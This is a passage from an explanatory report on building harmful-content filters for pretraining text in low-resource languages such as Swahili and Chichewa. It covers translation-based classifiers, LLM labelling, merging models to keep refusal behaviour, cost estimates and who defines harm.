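A small, shared pool of labelled text makes such overlaps more likely. Onuoha and her co-authors traced four Swahili datasets to overlapping collections of tweets, including one dataset described as containing 101,014 labelled items. A developer who trained a filter on one of these datasets and a guard on another would probably give both the same blind spots. Testing the filter and guard on a third would not reveal them.

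#### When poor fluency protects

The first factor may be much lower in a low-resource language. Aziz and colleagues tested their models on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing would score about 25%. Qwen scored 26.9% in Swahili and Gemma 23.0% in Yoruba. The highest score in any of the four languages was Llama's 34.5% in Swahili. Models this weak could hardly explain a dangerous technique in those languages, even if they never refused.

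Writing abuse takes far less ability than conveying dangerous technical knowledge, so poor fluency protects people less from abuse. A model that fails a biology test in Yoruba may still be able to write an insult in Yoruba. This protection from poor fluency also disappears as models improve. Raising the first factor in the table from 0.1 to 0.5 increases harmful answers fivefold unless refusal or the guard also improves.

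### Adding a language to a finished model

Many communities will get a capable model in their language only when someone adapts an existing one. This is usually done through continued pretraining, which trains the model on a large amount of text in the new language. If a team does this to a chatbot that has already had safety training, the chatbot is exposed to any unfiltered text after it has been trained to refuse harmful requests.

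In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful method from Microsoft, which they used for Māori and for Chichewa, a language of Malawi. Their main source of Chichewa web text was FineWeb2, which has no toxicity filter. They had a large language model rewrite every document to improve it and remove toxic or harmful material. How much of this material the model removes depends on how well it reads Chichewa. They also added machine translations of educational English pages.

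They then combined three models that share a starting point: the original pretrained model (G_PT), its version with post-training (G_IT), and a Chichewa expert (E), which they made by training G_PT on Chichewa text and instructions. Adding and subtracting the models' weights gives a merged model:

M = G_PT + α(G_IT − G_PT) + β(E − G_PT)

The number α scales the changes from the original developer's post-training, including refusal, and β scales the changes from the Chichewa training. The merge is meant to keep the model's safety behaviour without repeating the safety training. But α and β apply to all languages at once, so a merged model could keep refusing harmful requests in English and still answer them in Chichewa. Developers can check this by comparing refusal in both languages before and after the merge.

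Filtering harmful content out of training data may not be enough to preserve a model's refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Upadhayay and Behzadan took models that already had safety training, trained them further on new languages, including artificial ones, and found that safety could get worse even when all the new text was harmless. A team that adapts a chatbot to a new language would need to repeat some of the safety training, ideally in that language.

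For languages with almost no text, Zamir and colleagues suggest translating instead. In their example, a program translates a question from Inuktitut (an Inuit language of Canada) into English, an English model answers it, and the program translates the answer back. Refusal and the guard can then work in English, where they are strongest, as long as the translation preserves what makes a request harmful.

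### What an experiment on filtering and refusal would need

As Lemofouet and colleagues describe them, none of the 50 studies varied the filtering of pretraining text and then measured refusal in a low-resource language. The closest is a 2026 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained open models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on all of o1-mini's answers made the models up to 16.6 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests, and removing ambiguous refusals from the training examples made the increase smaller. That experiment concerns the quality of refusal examples in post-training, not harmful web pages in pretraining text, so the claim that missing filters weaken refusal is an inference.

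Aziz and colleagues' test included seven languages that each make up 0.1% to 1% of Common Crawl. The Shutterstock word list that Google used for mC4 covers five of them but not Greek or Hebrew. The three models refused an average of 81% of harmful prompts in Greek and Hebrew and 78% in the other five. This rough comparison gives no sign that a word list improves refusal, but it includes only two languages without a list, and it is unclear whether the developers of the three models used the list.

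The two-model experiment proposed for toxic Swahili text could also test this link, if researchers counted how often each model refuses. With n prompts per model and a refusal rate near p, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about:

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 572 prompts and a refusal rate of 44%, the test could miss an effect smaller than about six percentage points. Results also vary between training runs, so each model would need several runs. Researchers would have to score the answers as well as count the refusals, because a filter could make the remaining answers less harmful without changing the refusal rate.

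## Ways to build filters for languages without labelled data

An experiment on filtering Swahili text would first need a Swahili filter, and labelled data to train one is scarce. Developers can work around missing labels by translating the text into English, translating labelled English examples into the target language, applying an existing multilingual classifier, or having a large model label the text. All four methods still need speakers of the language to check the results.

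### Translating the text into English

A developer can filter Swahili pages without Swahili labels by machine-translating each page into English and scoring the translation with an English toxicity classifier. If the score is above a threshold, the developer removes the original page. The method requires translating the whole corpus.

*Translate, then Detect*, a study from Meta, tests 27 combinations of translators and classifiers. It measures accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The table compares the best AUC from translation with the best from a classifier that reads the original text but was not trained on similar data.

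| Language | Documents in FineWeb2 | AUC, original text | AUC, English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 million | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Portuguese | 190 million | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 58 million | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 48 million | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | 36 million | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 21 million | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Telugu | 2.8 million | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Translation did better than the other method in 13 of the 16 languages, but in four of those (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) both methods scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. That leaves nine languages in which translation did better than both the other method and guessing. The four low-scoring languages share a dataset with Hindi, so the dataset's labels may be at fault, but reversing them would only raise Hindi's score from 0.44 to 0.56.

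Amharic, which has the least text of all the languages tested, had the highest score with translation, 0.99, compared with 0.88 for a classifier trained on Amharic labels. This is surprising because the translator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. When the researchers used the same two classifiers for every language, translation helped more in languages with more text and better translators. The method may therefore help least where filters are scarcest. Lemofouet and colleagues write that translation always does better in most low-resource languages, a stronger claim than these results support.

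Chatbots also sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, so the pages a filter most needs to catch may stay untranslated. Further training on translation examples reduced refusals in every language and improved AUC in 11 of the 17, most of them high-resource. A developer could record each refusal as a hint that the page is harmful.

Hugging Face has already used Google's Gemma 3 27B to translate FineWeb2 text from more than 500 languages into English, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026). A developer could run an English harmful-content classifier on those translations and remove the originals of any it flags.

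### Translating the labels instead

A cheaper option is to translate a set of labelled English comments into Swahili and train a Swahili classifier on them. The finished classifier needs no translator. But if the translator softens an insult, the classifier learns that a polite Swahili sentence is toxic.

Machine translation can lose what makes a comment harmful, which seems to have happened in *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a filter that Singapore's government uses. The team had GPT-4o-mini translate comments from Singlish, a colloquial English that borrows from Chinese, Malay and other languages, into Malay and Tamil. A classifier trained only on the Singlish comments had an F1 score of 50.9% on a Tamil test. Adding the translations lowered it to 23.1%, and training on the Tamil translations alone gave 21.2%. After reading some of the translations, the team suspected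 that the model had lost the toxicity or misunderstood the context.

Slang is hard to translate, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a better translator might avoid some of the damage. Checking the translations also helps. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 translated examples that passed a quality check worked at least as well as 200,000 unchecked ones, although the project used them to teach a chatbot which answers people prefer, not to train a filter. In another project, CultureGuard, models generated safety examples adapted to local culture, and native speakers validated them. A guard model trained on 386,000 of these examples in nine languages beat models trained on translated English data.

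Zamir and colleagues test translation programs by translating English sentences into a language and back, then comparing the result with the original. This method needs no labelled or bilingual text. But they deliberately excluded adult content from their 1,250 test sentences, so a developer building a harm filter would have to add insults and sexual text. The test can also miss errors, since an English insult that the program leaves untranslated still matches the original.

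### Using a classifier on a language it was not trained on

A multilingual language model gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, at least in languages well represented in its training data. A classifier trained on these embeddings with English labels may therefore recognize some Swahili abuse without Swahili labels or translation.

Results vary widely between languages. In *Translate, then Detect*, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments had an AUC of 0.81 in Russian and 0.79 in French, but 0.57 in Thai, which is little better than guessing. The classifier that scored highly on original Arabic text supports Arabic, so its score is not evidence of this kind of transfer.

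Tan and colleagues had better results with OpenAI embeddings. They trained a small classifier on Singlish and English, with almost no text purely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. Its F1 score was between 78% and 88% in Chinese and Malay, and 67% in Tamil. The training text included some Chinese and Malay words, because Singlish contains words from both. The Tamil score was only 41% on test cases written by native speakers, some of which were deliberately tricky.

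The Tamil score ranged from 3.8% to 66.6% depending on which of six embedding models the team used. Two of the other models placed English sentences and their Tamil translations closer together than the best-scoring model did, so this common test of multilingual quality would have picked the wrong model. A small set of labelled Tamil examples would have been a better guide.

### Having a large model label the examples

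A large language model can label a sample of pages to train a much smaller classifier, as Llama 3.1 did for Celadon. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Towards Safer Pretraining* to build HarmFormer, a filter for English-centred web data.

The developers of HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters, first had two experts label 491 web pages. For each of five kinds of harm, the experts marked a page as safe, toxic or "topical", meaning that it discusses the harm without promoting it. The developers then refined a prompt for GPT-4o until its labels matched the experts' reasonably well, with an F1 of 83% for toxic pages. They used GPT-4o to label 3 million pages and trained HarmFormer on about 253,000 of them.

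HarmFormer's F1 for toxic pages was 85%, measured against GPT-4o's labels rather than people's. GPT-4o found 79% of the pages that the experts called toxic, and HarmFormer found 81% of the pages that GPT-4o called toxic. If those misses are independent, HarmFormer would find only about 64% of the pages the experts would call toxic. On a separate set of sentences labelled by people, its F1 was 73%. It was best at sexual content (91%) and worst at hate and violence (51%), where it often mistook news reports of hateful incidents for hate.

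Mendu and colleagues leave other languages for future work. Their design could carry over, since a version built on the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa scored 82%, one point below the equivalent English-only version. The labels are the greater risk, since the same prompt had an F1 of 64% with Gemini 2 Flash and 35% with Gemma 2 27B. A prompt that works for one model in English may therefore fail for another model, or for the same model in Swahili. For six of seven low-resource languages in *Translate, then Detect*, asking Llama 3.1 8B to judge texts was less accurate than translating them and using an ordinary classifier.

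A multilingual version of the method already exists. For *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) had several leading models label documents in 57 languages, then trained small models to reproduce the labels. Each document gets 18 labels, including a five-level safety rating and a flag for personal data. Some commercial models refused to label harmful documents, so people labelled a few by hand. The largest of the small models had an overall agreement score of 0.78 with Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure combines 17 kinds of label across many languages, so it is a poor measure of agreement on safety ratings in any one language. The team has released labels for more than 3 billion documents, but only in English and 14 European languages.

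### The cost of filtering a billion tokens

Paid translation services often charge by the character:

cost = tokens × characters per token × price per character

At four characters per token and an assumed price of $20 per million characters, translating a billion tokens would cost:

1,000,000,000 × 4 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $80,000

The bill would be lower in a language whose words the tokenizer breaks into shorter pieces.

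Running an open translation model is far cheaper. *TranslateGemma* tests Google's models on 55 languages and reports that the 4-billion-parameter version rivals a general-purpose model three times its size. Its speed on this task is uncertain, but Idahl and colleagues' labelling model of the same size generates 3,900 tokens a second on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). The table assumes the same speed for translation and a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

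| Task | Amount of text | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the corpus with a paid service | 4 billion characters | $80,000 |
| Translate the corpus with an open model | 1 billion tokens | about $210 (71 GPU-hours) |
| Translate 100,000 labelled comments with a paid service | 20 million characters | $400 |
| Label every page with Idahl and colleagues' model | about 1 million pages | about $30 (10 GPU-hours) |

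Many low-resource languages have so few pages that the sampling step may be unnecessary. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3 million pages, while FineWeb2 has only 280,355 documents in Amharic. A developer could have a large model label every Amharic page and skip the small classifier. This would cost little, so the main obstacle is the quality of the labels, which only people who read Amharic can check.

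### Setting a threshold with a native speaker

To set a threshold for a new language, a developer can sort the pages into bands by score and have a speaker read some from each. In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 pages, the speaker might read 700.

| Score | Pages in the corpus | Pages read | Harmful pages found | Estimated harmful pages in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 500 | 100 | 80 | 400 |
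| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1,500 | 100 | 40 | 600 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 5,000 | 100 | 10 | 500 |
| Below 0.5 | 93,000 | 400 | 2 | 465 |

The corpus has an estimated 1,965 harmful pages. A threshold of 0.9 would remove 500 pages with 80% precision but only 20% recall. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would give 50% precision and 51% recall. At 0.5, the filter would remove 7,000 pages and catch 76% of the harmful ones, but almost four in five of the removed pages would be harmless.

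The recall figures are much less certain than the precision figures because they depend on the two harmful pages found in the lowest band. That band could plausibly contain from about 60 to 1,700 harmful pages, so recall at a threshold of 0.5 could be from 47% to 96%.

#### Measuring how common a harm is

To estimate how common harmful pages are in the whole corpus, the speaker should read a random sample. The number of pages needed is:

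n = z² × p(1 − p) / E²

Here p is the expected rate, E is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point:

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 753

At a minute per page, reading about 750 pages would take 12 or 13 hours. Halving the margin of error would quadruple the number of pages. If the expected rate were 5%, the speaker would need to read about 1,825 pages for the same one-point margin. The speaker can read fewer pages if the subset is very small. For a subset of N = 1,000 pages, a sample of n = 750 shrinks to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), or about 430.

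With 100 lines, the usual sample in the largest past audit, the margin around a 2% rate is almost three percentage points.

### What a language loses when pages are removed

A filter can do a lot of damage if it mistakes topical pages, such as advice on preventing suicide or articles about sexual health, for toxic ones. Mendu and colleagues used a prompt to label pages from FineWeb, an English corpus, and found that 3.9% were toxic and 10.6% were topical. At those rates, a filter that removed 80% of the toxic pages and 30% of the topical ones would remove 3,120 toxic pages and 3,180 topical ones from every 100,000 pages. English has plenty of other pages on subjects like suicide prevention, but a language like Amharic may have only a few.

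Filters can also remove harmless text written in dialect. Arnett and colleagues cite earlier findings that blocking pornography also reduces the amount of African American English in the data. A classifier trained on standard Swahili could similarly flag harmless text in Sheng, the Swahili-based slang of young people in Nairobi.

These losses are a strong reason not to delete every page above a rough threshold, but a weaker reason to keep pornographic spam, because it teaches a model little about the language.

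### Alternatives to removal

OSCAR and GlotCC tag harmful text instead of removing it, so developers who train a model can decide what to filter out. Tags with several levels, like Idahl and colleagues' safety ratings, let developers remove only the worst pages or choose a different cut-off for each language. Developers can also include tags in the text the model is trained on. According to Arnett and colleagues, Google marked part of the training text for PaLM 2 with control tokens based on toxicity scores. This lets the model learn from toxic text while associating it with a label.

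Down-weighting means showing the model flagged pages less often. It suits low-resource languages well because developers often repeat pages in these languages during training. If a training recipe shows each page eight times, showing flagged pages only once would cut exposure to them by 87.5%, and the model would still learn something from pages flagged by mistake. But even one showing may be too many for pages containing personal data or weapons knowledge.

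Arnett and colleagues propose adding a content warning to mildly toxic texts and having a model rewrite the most toxic ones. Zamir and colleagues similarly rewrite Chichewa text. Rewriting saves scarce text but can introduce errors and unnatural phrasing, especially if the model writes the language poorly.

Publishing documentation about a filter lets outsiders find and correct mistakes, though it protects nobody directly. For each language, developers could publish the filter's definition of harm, its threshold, the share of text it removed and the error rates that speakers found. They could also give researchers controlled access to samples of the removed pages. A Khmer speaker could then notice that a filter was deleting recipes, which the developer might otherwise never discover.

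### Who decides what counts as harmful

All four methods can apply English ideas of harm to another language, as translated safety tests do. A 2026 study by Shukla and colleagues, cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that some harms change meaning in translation, so safety systems miss them. Mendu and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own categories, giving the example of a page that recommends head massages, which could offend people in cultures where the head is sacred.

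LionGuard 2 is evidence for building filters locally. Its six categories (hate, insults, sexual content, self-harm, violence and misconduct) look much like those of other systems, but the Singapore team defined them for local use, and most of the examples came from Singaporean forums. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English datasets alone. Adding the English datasets to the local comments raised the score only to 81.5%. The training set had just 26,207 texts. The labels came from three language models chosen because they agreed best with six human labellers.

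The filter also beat several commercial systems on Singlish, Chinese and Malay tests. Part of this advantage comes from scoring every system against LionGuard's own categories, which puts filters with other definitions at a disadvantage. A team working on Wolof would face a harder task, because Singapore has a well-funded government technology agency and a local language close to English.

Even when local people control a filter, someone still has to decide whose views count. LionGuard's misconduct category includes conduct that is illegal or not socially acceptable. In a country that criminalizes homosexuality, a filter with a similar category could remove health advice for gay men, and most local labellers might approve. A developer can reduce this risk by recruiting labellers from groups targeted by abuse as well as from the majority. Keeping separate scores for hate, sexual content and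 illegality would also help, because someone who disagrees with one local definition could ignore that score and still use the others.
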